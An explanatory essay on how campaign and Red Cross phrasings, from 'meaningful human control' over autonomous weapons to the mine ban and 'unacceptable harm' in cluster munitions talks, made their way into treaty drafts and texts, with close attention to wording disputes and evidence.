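# How civil society framings became diplomatic vocabulary in arms control and AI

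## What does it take for a campaign phrase to become diplomatic vocabulary?

Governments often argue for years over the wording of treaties that limit or ban weapons. Since the 1990s, campaign groups and the Red Cross have coined, revived or popularised expressions that diplomats later used in talks about anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and weapons that select their own targets. Researchers in international relations study this as part of how new standards of behaviour spread among states. They call a person or group that tries to persuade states to accept such a standard a norm entrepreneur.

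In April 2013 Article 36, a small British group that works on legal controls on weapons, asked the UK government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) reports that within three years states were using the phrase in United Nations talks in Geneva. By December 2025 the working draft in those talks, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained the words "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which include part of the campaign's phrase but not "meaningful". It is harder to determine whether Article 36 is responsible for the part that survived.

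The drafters in Geneva belong to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States set the group up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how people may fight wars, underlies these talks. Fighters must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions to spare civilians, and not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. IHL also forbids weapons that by their nature strike indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering. These rules cover every weapon, including those not yet invented, so anyone who wants a new treaty has to explain what it would add. People outside the talks can appeal to an old clause in IHL, which says that where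 no treaty covers a case, people remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause dates from 1899, and the GGE copied it into its draft.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral body. The Geneva Conventions give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war, and governments expect to hear its view on how IHL applies to new weapons. It is not a campaign group, though it sometimes asks for the same things as campaigners. In August 2026 a working paper by the ICRC (2026) tied individual paragraphs of the GGE's draft to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. That November the ICRC put "meaningful human control" in the title of a public appeal to states, *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026). Delegates who would discount the phrase in a campaign leaflet probably find it harder to discount in an ICRC appeal.

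### How a weapons treaty gets its words

Work on a treaty starts with a mandate, the sentence or two in which states tell a group of diplomats what it may produce. The GGE's mandate up to 2026 was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international coalition against autonomous weapons. Almost every word is a concession. "Elements" are less than a finished text, "formulate" is less than "negotiate", and an "instrument" could be a treaty or only a declaration. Diplomats call this deliberate vagueness constructive ambiguity, and they use it so that parties who disagree can all accept the wording.

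The chair of the group then writes a draft and revises it after each round of talks. Small changes to the draft can matter a good deal. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the meetings, lists some of the changes the GGE's chair made for 2026 in its newsletter, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The chair replaced "user" with "operator" and "death" with "loss of life", and moved the passage on human judgement and control from the part that restates existing IHL to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. That move bears on whether states regard human control as something the law already requires or as something new.

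Campaigners can reach the text most easily here. They can attend and speak at many of these meetings, but they cannot insist on a paragraph or block one. They need a delegation to ask for their wording, or a chair who likes it. For this reason they write documents such as Article 36's (2024) passage-by-passage comments on the chair's draft of July 2024, which give friendly delegates arguments to use in the room.

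When delegations disagree about a word, the chair puts it in square brackets, sometimes with an alternative beside it. The December 2025 draft still had brackets around its opening clause, which limits the definition of an autonomous weapon to the purposes of the CCW. The rest was only provisional, under the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A phrase can therefore stay in a draft for years without brackets and still be removed on the last night of negotiations.

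If a treaty does emerge, the phrase's legal force depends on where it appears and which verb goes with it. A preamble sets out the reasons for the treaty and helps lawyers interpret the articles, but only the articles impose duties, and only if the verb is strong enough. In the GGE's draft, certain uses of autonomous weapons are "prohibited", but the operative line on human judgement and control is that states "should ensure" it. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that, under this draft, a lack of such control would not clearly make a weapon illegal.

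### Consensus forums and willing states

The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any member can stop a decision by objecting. The same rule applies to the GGE, whose terms in CCW GGE (2022) require it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

The effect on wording was easy to see in November 2026, when the CCW's members met to decide what the GGE should do next. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its operative parts were all in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference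 to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold openly supports a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same result, two more years of work on an "instrument" whose legal force the CCW's 128 parties will settle later.

States that want to move faster have two other routes. They can vote in the UN General Assembly, where 163 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons three weeks before the Geneva meeting (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Or a group of willing governments can start its own process, invite others who accept its aim, and write rules of procedure that let a large majority adopt the text. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions came about this second way. Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed both routes for autonomous weapons.

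In forums that work by consensus, vague or old phrases tend to last because no state objects to them enough to block them. A treaty negotiated only by willing states can keep a campaign's sharper wording, but the governments that own most of the weapons may never sign it. A campaign's exact words in such a treaty may therefore be weaker evidence of persuasion than a diluted version that Russia or the United States has allowed through.

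### What theories of norms imply about words

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the American political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink, is still the best-known account of how norms spread. It describes a life cycle in three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments, mostly out of conviction. If enough governments agree, the process reaches a tipping point and a "norm cascade" begins, in which more governments join because they want their peers' approval, whether or not anyone has convinced them. In the last stage, internalization, officials follow the norm out of habit and debate subsides. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at very roughly a third of all states, provided these include the states without which the norm would fail to achieve its purpose.

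If phrases follow the same course, a phrase would begin with a few people who can explain exactly what they mean by it, spread quickly through the speeches of governments that have thought about it much less, and end up in military manuals, where no one notices it as a slogan. Its meaning is most at risk in the middle stage, because a government that mainly wants credit for using the right words has no reason to ask for precise ones.

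Support from many states is not enough to produce a cascade. In November 2026, 98 states supported or were open to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Jurist. That is about half the UN's membership, well past the life cycle model's one-third threshold, yet the Geneva talks still stalled. The model can account for this because the hold-outs were military powers whose absence would make the treaty largely ineffective. But if one can decide afterwards which states were critical, the model will fit most outcomes.

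Sikkink also wrote a book with Margaret Keck that year, *Activists Beyond Borders*, about the networks through which campaigners in different countries work together. Much of it is about framing, which means presenting an issue so that people judge it by one aspect. In their clearest example, campaigners replaced "female circumcision" with "female genital mutilation". This broke the link with male circumcision, which many people saw as a private or religious matter, and made the practice a question of violence against women. Keck and Sikkink found that networks did best with issues that involved bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short causal chain leading to somebody responsible. If so, phrases that mention a victim should do better than phrases about procedure. "Meaningful human control" does not fit this prediction well, since it mentions neither a victim nor anyone responsible.

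*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price 1998) uses the landmine campaign to show that campaigners can teach states what their interests are, even in matters of security. One technique it identifies is grafting, which means attaching a new norm to one that people already accept, as mine campaigners did with the taboo on chemical weapons. If Price is right, the phrases that get into drafts most easily will sound familiar to lawyers. The ICRC's August 2026 paper does this kind of grafting paragraph by paragraph.

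Grafting a new rule onto existing law, though, makes it easier to argue that existing law is enough. The British foreign office minister Alistair Burt made that argument in March 2013, when a member of parliament asked about a ban on autonomous weapons, and Russia was still making it in November 2026. Campaigners have to present the rule as close enough to existing law to be respectable, but different enough to be worth a treaty.

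### Five levels of uptake

"Uptake" here means how far a phrase has entered the official language of states. It has five levels, and each requires more of a government than the one before.

| Level | Where the phrase appears | What it costs a state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Campaign use | Reports, open letters and statements by groups outside government | Nothing |
| 2. State speeches | A minister or delegate uses it on the record | Little; the next speaker can drop it |
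| 3. Official drafts or mandates | A chair's text, a group's report, or the decision that sets up talks | No legal duty, but opponents must now argue for taking it out |
| 4. Treaty preamble | The reasons and aims at the head of a treaty | No duty by itself, but it guides the reading of the articles |
| 5. Binding article | A rule, or a definition on which a rule depends | A legal duty for every state that joins |

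Even an influential ICRC statement does not count as a state speech, because the ICRC has no vote. General Assembly resolutions and summit declarations go at level three because governments have agreed on their wording but have not put it in a treaty. A phrase can skip a level or fall back one. The level records where a phrase appears and is not evidence of who put it there.

### A test for claims of influence

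Campaigns like to take credit for treaties, and governments sometimes like to give it, so a claim that a campaign's phrase shaped an official text should meet three conditions before anyone believes it. The phrase should have a documented, dated first use. Its route from that document into the official text should be traceable through particular speeches, working papers or drafts. There should also be a plausible account of what states would have said without the phrase.

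An invented example shows why the last condition matters. In 2031, a group called Quiet Harbours publishes a report on armed sea drones and demands an end to "needless civilian loss", a phrase nobody can find in earlier writing on the subject. A sympathetic delegate quotes it in a speech, the chair puts it in a draft, and in 2034 it appears in the preamble of a new protocol. Both the first use and the route into the protocol are clear. But a historian then finds that in 2030 four governments had already tabled a preamble about "avoidable loss of civilian life", adapted from the IHL duty to take precautions in attack. Without Quiet Harbours, the protocol would have used a slightly different adjective with the same meaning, so the group can claim to have supplied the wording but not to have changed the treaty.

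Real cases are harder to judge because nobody can rerun the talks without the campaign. The best available comparison is with what governments were saying before the phrase appeared, or in parallel talks where no one was pressing it. There is good evidence that Article 36 was the first to use "meaningful human control". Moyes was describing his own organisation when he claimed that it coined the phrase, but *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also credits Article 36 with the concept. There is also at least some evidence of a route from the campaign to governments. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records Austria and Belgium telling the GGE that they would have preferred the word "meaningful" in the draft.

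The last condition raises a problem. On 26 March 2013, shortly before Article 36 published its paper, the defence minister Lord Astor told the House of Lords that British weapons "will always be under human control". Article 36 quoted the promise and built on it. The British government was therefore already using the phrase "human control", and the campaign can have added at most the demand that this control be "meaningful" and apply to each attack.

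A campaign can win its demand without its phrase. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch told the GGE that it would accept a ban on systems lacking either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because the substance mattered more than the term. A search for the campaign's phrase would miss a success of that kind. Governments also sometimes keep the phrase and drop the demand, so each case has to be checked for both.

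## How did anti-personnel mines become a humanitarian issue in treaty text?

For most of the twentieth century, armies faced few legal limits on laying anti-personnel mines, small charges that explode when someone steps on them or catches a tripwire. Governments first agreed detailed rules in 1980, in Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocol treated mines as lawful weapons but restricted their use. Armies were not to aim them at civilians and had to record the locations of planned minefields. *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines* traces the convention to expert meetings that the ICRC held in the 1970s.

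The CCW's members amended the protocol in May 1996 but kept the same approach. The new version made whoever lays mines responsible for clearing them when the fighting ends. A technical annex specified which mines armies could still use, including the metal each must contain so that a detector can find it. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban, as Maslen and Herby (1998) report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, but the consensus rule prevented them from getting one.

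### From the hospital to the defence ministry

Meanwhile, doctors and human rights researchers had begun to describe anti-personnel mines by what they did to people living nearby. In 1991 Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published a report on Cambodia subtitled *The Coward's War*, and two years later a global survey, *Landmines: A Deadly Legacy*. Both groups were among the six organisations that launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. Others among the six cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* begins its account with the campaign's launch.

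Governments picked up this language early. The US State Department titled its 1993 report *Hidden Killers: The Global Problem with Uncleared Landmines* and changed the subtitle to *The Global Landmine Crisis* in the 1994 edition. The US government was therefore describing mines as a humanitarian emergency in a report title three years before the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which it refused to sign.

The ICRC took up the issue because its surgeons were treating more and more mine injuries. In February 1994 it decided that only a total ban would work, and in 1995 it launched its first public campaign. Persuading defence ministries was harder. In January 1994, military experts whom the ICRC had gathered from several governments agreed unanimously that anti-personnel mines were a legitimate weapon with no workable substitute.

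The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996) studied how mines had performed in war. Patrick Blagden, a former British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance, wrote the main text from published sources. He considered 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Even professional armies had seldom marked and mapped their minefields as the law and their own manuals required. This undercut Protocol II's premise that good rules could contain the harm. In February 1996 a group of serving and retired officers endorsed the conclusion that the mines' limited usefulness was "far outweighed by the appalling humanitarian consequences of their use".

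The officers' unanimity is weak evidence, because the 1994 experts had unanimously taken the opposite view. The officers in 1996 spoke for themselves, not their governments, and an organisation that already wanted a ban had invited them. Blagden also reported facts that did not help the case. American and British army studies had found no obvious replacement for mines, and mines had been all too effective at controlling civilian populations. But defence ministries had no comparable study to counter his. Price, in his work on the campaign, calls this reversing the burden of proof, since governments had never had to show that mines were useful and people were now asking them to.

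The argument is still unresolved. Ten officers who met in 2004 under ICRC auspices reaffirmed the study. More recently, two ICRC specialists, Tollefsen and Evans, argued in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that new technology has made mines even less relevant. Meanwhile, several European governments moved to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

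### Fourteen months from Ottawa to Ottawa

Canada, unhappy with the result in Geneva, invited states that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. At the closing session, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The ICRC's president and the ICBL backed the idea at once. The proposal surprised the governments in the room, only about 50 of which had publicly supported a worldwide ban. Even so, 121 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

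The "Ottawa process" ran outside the UN. Austria wrote three drafts of the treaty, which governments discussed at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Of the 156 states at the Brussels conference in June 1997, 97 signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban, and only states that supported it could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo that September. If they could not reach consensus on a point, they could decide it by a two-thirds majority.

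These rules helped the campaign's wording at least as much as its arguments did. Russia, China and India either stayed away from Oslo or attended only as observers. African states, several of them badly mined, made up about a third of the participants, and according to Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997), they were united enough to deny concessions a two-thirds majority. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never had to call a vote. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had taken up the cause of mine victims, died the day before the conference opened, and Maslen and Herby also credit the press attention that followed.

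### Borrowing from the chemical weapons ban

Price's claim that campaigners grafted the mine ban onto the taboo against chemical weapons is easy to check in the documents. In a simple version of the comparison, *Friend or Foe?* estimates that mines had probably caused more death and injury over 50 years than nuclear and chemical weapons combined.

At the Vienna meeting in February 1997, the ICRC answered some delegates who worried that a treaty would be worthless without every major power and a strict inspection system. It pointed out that some states had taken decades to ratify the 1925 ban on gas warfare, and that two great powers had voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Most states had respected both rules anyway, though neither included provisions for verification. The comparison gave governments a reason to go ahead without the United States or Russia.

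Austria modelled its first draft of the mine treaty partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the UN General Assembly had endorsed in 1992. Each party to the finished treaty undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do so. Both phrases also appear in the first article of the chemical convention. The convention was also a model for the mine treaty's ban on reservations, which are declarations by which a state opts out of particular clauses.

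This shows that the older ban was useful to the drafters. It is weaker evidence that campaign speeches led them to it, because a diplomat who had to write a total ban in late 1996 would probably have turned to the most recent one anyway.

Austria's first draft also echoed the CCW's full title, prohibiting mines on the ground that they "are deemed to be excessively injurious and to have indiscriminate effects". Austria removed the clause after several governments objected that it implied their use of mines had been illegal. Few governments will sign a treaty that implies they have broken the law.

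The humanitarian label also affected how much verification the treaty requires. States that saw it as a disarmament treaty wanted inspections like those for chemical weapons. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland replied that it was mainly a humanitarian treaty, so detailed verification was unnecessary and might deter countries from joining. The treaty ended up with annual reports and fact-finding missions that a majority of the parties can authorise. One senior source complained to Velin that this was a "loose system" and a bad precedent.

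### Why one adverb mattered

The 1996 protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person touches it or comes near. The 1997 treaty uses almost the same definition but omits "primarily".

According to a footnote in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, the ICRC feared that someone could defend an obvious anti-personnel mine by claiming some other "primary" purpose for it. An army might say, for instance, that its small mines existed mainly to protect its anti-tank mines. Such a claim loosened some restrictions under the protocol, but under a total ban it could have kept a whole class of weapons legal.

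Governments that liked the word "primarily" had a more innocent reason for it. Many anti-tank mines carry anti-handling devices, which go off when someone tampers with the mine. Austria explained in a declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, that "primarily" was meant to make clear that such devices did not turn an anti-tank mine into an anti-personnel one. Germany and more than 20 other delegations had made the same point when they adopted the protocol.

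Austria's first draft of the new treaty kept the ambiguous definition. In Vienna the ICRC and the ICBL both pressed to remove "primarily", and delegates split about evenly. The second draft, dated 14 March 1997, replaced the word with the German explanation, written as a separate sentence. This closed the loophole, which governments had said they did not want, while still giving them the exemption they had asked for.

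This is the strongest case for campaign influence on the treaty's wording. The demand is on record, the change followed within weeks, and the first draft shows what a government that wanted a ban would have written on its own. However, this account comes from Maslen and Herby, who belonged to the ICRC's delegation in Oslo. A delegation might also have raised the matter without the campaign, since some of the states that wanted to keep the old definition admitted that it was unclear.

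The new wording did not fully settle how sensitive an anti-handling device could be. A very sensitive one can kill someone who brushes against an anti-tank mine by accident. In Oslo, Britain proposed defining the device as one that reacts when someone tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it. Several governments said that anything more sensitive would count as an anti-personnel mine. The treaty does not state that reading explicitly, and governments still disagree about it.

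### What the preamble contains

The treaty, printed in full in the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* (1997), begins with the statement that mines "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", most of them "innocent and defenceless civilians and especially children". Mines also block economic development and keep refugees from going home. The parties describe themselves as "wishing to do their utmost" for mine victims, though the ICRC had asked for a stronger verb than "wishing".

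A later paragraph stresses "the role of public conscience in furthering the principles of humanity", gives the call for a ban as evidence of it, and names the Red Cross movement and the ICBL. This language comes from an IHL clause of 1899. The ICRC had brought it back into the mines debate by 1996, when the Phnom Penh Post's *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"*, a comment article setting out the ICRC's case, appealed to the "dictates of the public conscience". The 1899 clause used public conscience to protect people where there was no treaty, but by 1997 it had become a reason for having one, and the campaigning of private organisations was taken as proof of what it required.

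Velin describes another dispute over the principle that fighters must distinguish civilians from combatants. The United States and Britain did not want the preamble to suggest that mines are inherently indiscriminate, rather than indiscriminate only when used carelessly. The preamble's final paragraph bases the treaty on the distinction principle, which Velin counts as a defeat for the two governments. The defeat was only partial, because the paragraph does not say that mines always breach the principle. In 2025 the ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* still attributed that stronger claim to "some" people.

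The last dispute over the preamble was about whether to mention a rival forum, the Conference on Disarmament. The big mine producers sat in this UN negotiating body in Geneva, and any of them could block its decisions. France, Germany and the United States wanted the mention. Mexico and Ireland thought that calling the conference's work complementary would make the new treaty look unfinished. The drafters listed the conference among the places where states would promote the ban and dropped the idea of complementarity. Both sides could accept this wording, a harmless case of constructive ambiguity.

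### The exceptions refused in Oslo

The United States joined the talks only in August 1997. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea and proposed an exemption there for forces under a UN command. It also wanted to keep an anti-tank system that scatters anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank mines. It therefore proposed that the definition of an anti-handling device cover devices placed "near" a mine as well as those attached to it, so that the smaller mines would count as anti-handling devices. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

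When the Korean exemption failed, the Americans asked to defer some obligations for nine years. The Spokesman-Review calculated that, together with the ten years the treaty already allowed for clearing mines, this could have delayed full compliance for up to 19 years. The Americans lost that too, and withdrew before a vote they expected to lose. Delegates told Velin that China and Russia would have stayed out even of a much weaker text, so there was little to gain from weakening it for Washington. The treaty has an exception for mines that armies keep to train people in clearance, although Axworthy boasted that it had "no exceptions and no loopholes". The ICBL had objected in vain that the treaty did not specify how many mines armies could keep for this purpose.

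On 17 September President Clinton explained his refusal in language that a campaigner could have written. Clinton's (1997) *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* calls mines "hidden killers" that "prey on innocent civilians". But he blamed the harm on older mines that stay live for decades. He argued that American mines destroyed themselves soon after a battle and, as far as he knew, had never hurt a civilian. He said that only one of the thousands tested had failed, by going off an hour late, and that the American mines in Korea lay in marked fields where no civilians lived.

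*Friend or Foe?* had tried to answer this argument in advance. The officers expected armies to scatter huge numbers of self-destructing mines from aircraft and artillery, with no way to map or mark them, and to keep laying more in a long war. They expected farmers to stay off the land whether or not the mines were still live. Human Rights Watch (1997) challenged the Korean case using the US military's own archives, which it read as showing that the mines were not essential to defending the South. Clinton was relying on tests and the officers on prediction, so neither had much evidence from actual wars.

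His other complaint was more convincing. The treaty allowed or banned protected anti-tank mines depending on whether the protective device touched the mine, so it banned his country's mines and allowed other countries'. That distinction came out of the bargaining in 1996, and it made no difference to a civilian who set off either device.

### How good were the numbers?

The best-known figures in the debate came from governments and the UN. In a 1994 report, the State Department estimated that there were about 84 million uncleared mines in 64 countries, while others spoke of more than 100 million. The UN calculated that, if all mine-laying stopped, clearance at current rates would take 1,100 years and cost $33 billion. Both figures are consistent with clearing 110 million mines at a rate of 100,000 a year for $300 each, so any error in the mine count would have caused a proportional error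 in the estimated time and cost.

On 29 November 1997, days before the signing ceremony, the medical coordinator of the ICRC's own campaign wrote in *Antipersonnel landmines* that the claim of over 100 million mines was a fiction, because no one knew how many there were (Giannou, 1997).

In September 1998, the State Department cut its global landmine estimate from 80–110 million to 60–70 million. An American official conceded that people had until recently been "making best guesses" (Disarmament Diplomacy, *New US Estimate of Scale of Landmines Crisis*, 1998). The new figure was also partly a guess. Landmine Monitor (1999), the ICBL's research project, describes how officials re-estimated 12 heavily mined countries, calculated the percentage difference from the UN's figures for them, and used it to produce a global total.

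In the mid-1990s the UN and the American government estimated that armies laid 2.5 million mines a year while clearance teams removed 80,000. Human Rights Watch accepted that this no longer seemed true by 1999. But the count of affected countries rose from 60–70 in earlier sources to 87 in Landmine Monitor's *Humanitarian Mine Action*.

Casualties are harder to judge. The State Department estimated about 2,000 a month, Clinton said more than 25,000 a year, and campaigners commonly said 26,000. Landmine Monitor (2015) gives about 25 recorded casualties a day for 1999, or roughly 9,000 a year, and ten a day for 2014. The early estimates may have been nearly three times too high, or the later count may have missed most of the victims, since many of the worst minefields were in places with no hospital records. The preamble's phrase "hundreds of people every week" fitted the 1997 estimates and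 was still roughly defensible in 1999, when there were about 175 recorded casualties a week.

Giannou's list of fictions also included the claim that "most victims are civilians". That claim has held up better than the mine count, at least for the years since the treaty. Civilians made up 80 per cent of recorded casualties in 2014 and, by the ICRC's figures, 84 per cent in 2023.

The inflated total seems to have done the campaign little harm. The revision came nine months after the signing, and less than two weeks later the treaty received the fortieth ratification needed to enter into force. The State Department presented the lower figure as good news. In USINFO's *Inderfurth Puts Number of Landmines at 60-70 Million* (1998), its special representative for demining calls it "still staggering, but clearly more manageable". The treaty's opponents had argued about Korea and tanks rather than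 the numbers, which were partly their own. The case for a ban would have been much the same with 60 million mines as with 110 million. A mine-action centre at James Madison University was still giving the old figure in 2020, in CISR's *Remnants of war*.

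## How did "unacceptable harm" decide which cluster munitions were banned?

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over an area. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground much as mines do. Armies valued cluster munitions far more than anti-personnel mines. In 2004 the US Defense Department told Congress that cluster munitions accounted for over 80 per cent of the army's fire support capability. Governments that might accept a ban on some cluster munitions were therefore likely to disagree about which ones.

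*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) gives the fullest account of the fight over which cluster munitions to ban. Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, attended many of the meetings and recorded more than 90 interviews. Norway, which led the campaign for a treaty, paid for the book.

### A weak mandate in Geneva

In the summer of 2006 Israel fired an estimated four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, mostly in the last few days of its war with Hizbullah. UN clearance staff thought perhaps a million had not exploded. That November the members of the CCW held their five-yearly review conference.

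Six states, including Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, wanted the conference to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Britain thought existing law was enough. It relied on a report that the Australian legal scholar Timothy McCormack had presented to the CCW in March, which found the general rules of IHL adequate if states applied them. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch said the report's evidence did not support this conclusion.

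Britain then drafted a weaker mandate with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Under it, experts would only "consider further the application and implementation of existing international humanitarian law", with a focus on cluster munitions. The conference adopted the mandate, and Mexico dissociated itself from it. On 17 November, as Disarmament Diplomacy reported, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited governments to Oslo to start work on a treaty outside the conference.

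### Who wrote the phrase?

The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* of 23 February 2007 committed states to conclude a treaty by 2008 that would ban making, keeping, trading or using "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

Steffen Kongstad, the Norwegian ambassador in charge of the project, and Pablo Macedo of Mexico polished the declaration through several drafts. Versions of its main phrase were already in use. In June 2006 Norwegian diplomats had told the CCW that they wanted to ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable humanitarian problems". Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch used the words "unacceptable harm" at the review conference on 8 November. Borrie mentions no earlier use, but he considers the phrase's origin unclear. On 17 November Støre spoke of "unacceptable humanitarian harm".

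The Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC), the main alliance of campaign groups, adopted the phrase "unacceptable harm" at a meeting in England in January 2007. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada had preferred a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions, because they thought more governments would accept it. Other groups, including Handicap International and Landmine Action, wanted an unequivocal ban. "Unacceptable harm" was a compromise that, in Borrie's account, nobody at the meeting particularly liked. Later that month some of these groups went to Oslo to help the Norwegians prepare the conference.

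The phrase thus came out of a small circle of diplomats and campaigners in constant contact, and the evidence does not support giving either side full credit. There is better evidence of what governments would have written without the phrase. At the review conference, 25 states had called for a ban on cluster munitions that created "serious humanitarian hazards because they are for example unreliable and/or inaccurate". The head of the Swiss delegation told Swissinfo that the Oslo text was "much in the vein" of this declaration.

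The two texts differ mainly in the clause beginning with "because", which appears only in the November wording. A government that believed its own bomblets were reliable could have used that clause to claim an exemption. The Oslo wording gave no reason why the harm was unacceptable, so it set no standard that a weapon could meet.

### Agreement first, definition later

The Norwegians knew that the draft declaration was constructively ambiguous. Germany wanted it to include a definition, preferably Germany's own. Britain and others had noticed that Støre's invitation referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, while the draft omitted "those" and so could mean that all cluster munitions cause such harm. Kongstad resisted most changes, and 46 of the 49 governments present joined the declaration, including France, Germany and Britain. Japan, Poland and Romania did not.

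Many European governments expected to give up their older cluster munitions and keep the newer ones. British officials already called the ones they meant to discard "dumb cluster munitions". States with no cluster munitions could read the commitment to ban those causing "unacceptable harm" as a promise to ban them all.

Within about five weeks the CMC had moved to the second reading. Its new appeal demanded a treaty "banning cluster munitions" and described them all as unreliable and inaccurate, adjectives that some members had wanted to use to pick out the worst weapons. In Vienna that December, France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain cited the ICRC's own phrase, "inaccurate and unreliable", in support of exceptions. The ICRC replied that the words described what was wrong with almost all existing cluster munitions and were not criteria for exempting some of them.

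The draft treaty for the Lima conference in May 2007 banned a defined set of cluster munitions because of the unacceptable harm they caused. The Vienna draft dropped "unacceptable harm" from its first article and used the mine treaty's "never under any circumstances" instead. Its second article defined a cluster munition as any munition designed to release explosive submunitions, then added "It does not mean the following" above three lettered lines of dots. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose an exclusion and persuade the others to accept it.

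The CMC had pressed for this structure. On 26 October its coordinator, Thomas Nash, wrote to the seven governments steering the process and warned them not to divide cluster munitions into good and bad ones. He wanted states seeking exceptions to provide "a higher level of evidence to justify their claims". Don MacKay of New Zealand, who ran the talks on definitions, gave a more practical reason for the structure. He found it easier to organise the discussion around "what's out and what's in". The steering governments had also kept the CMC at a distance that autumn, to Nash's frustration. Campaigners clearly wanted the blanks and explained in advance what effect they would have, but MacKay might well have left them there anyway.

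### What the M85 did in Lebanon

The weapon most likely to be exempted was the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism meant to set it off if it fails to explode on landing. According to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and unexploded bombs, many governments, including Norway's, bought it because its makers' tests showed failure rates as low as 1 per cent.

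British commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent for the M85 bomblets their forces fired in Iraq in 2003, as King, Dullum and Østern reported in *M85* (2007). At that rate, the 102,802 bomblets fired, mostly around Basra, would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds from each shell of 49 bomblets, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total. But that estimate relies on one man's memory, and clearance teams in Iraq had kept poor records.

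The evidence from Lebanon was better. Colin King had been a British army bomb-disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid and co-chaired the CMC. They confirmed 19 places where M85s had landed and studied six in detail. At three of these, they established failure rates of at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. At another, clearance teams found at least 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. If only 1 per cent had failed, 40 shells would have had to land there.

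The sample was not random, since clearance teams reported only places where they had found duds. At one site outside the six, another charity estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent, though it expected a fuller search to find more. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study, and a campaigner, Richard Moyes of Landmine Action, edited it. But other factors made the M85 look better than it was. The researchers left out duds from shells that had not opened properly, including 43 at a single site. The ground was mostly hard, and the gunners were professionals who were not under return fire. Even the lowest estimate from Lebanon was above the 1 per cent the makers claimed.

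The tests had been misleading partly because testers fired onto hard ground, where the impact fuze works well. The self-destruct mechanism is seldom needed there, so testers learn little about it. At an ICRC meeting in Montreux in April 2007, someone asked Dullum why Norway did not test in more realistic conditions. He replied that doing so regularly would create a big unexploded-ordnance problem in Norway.

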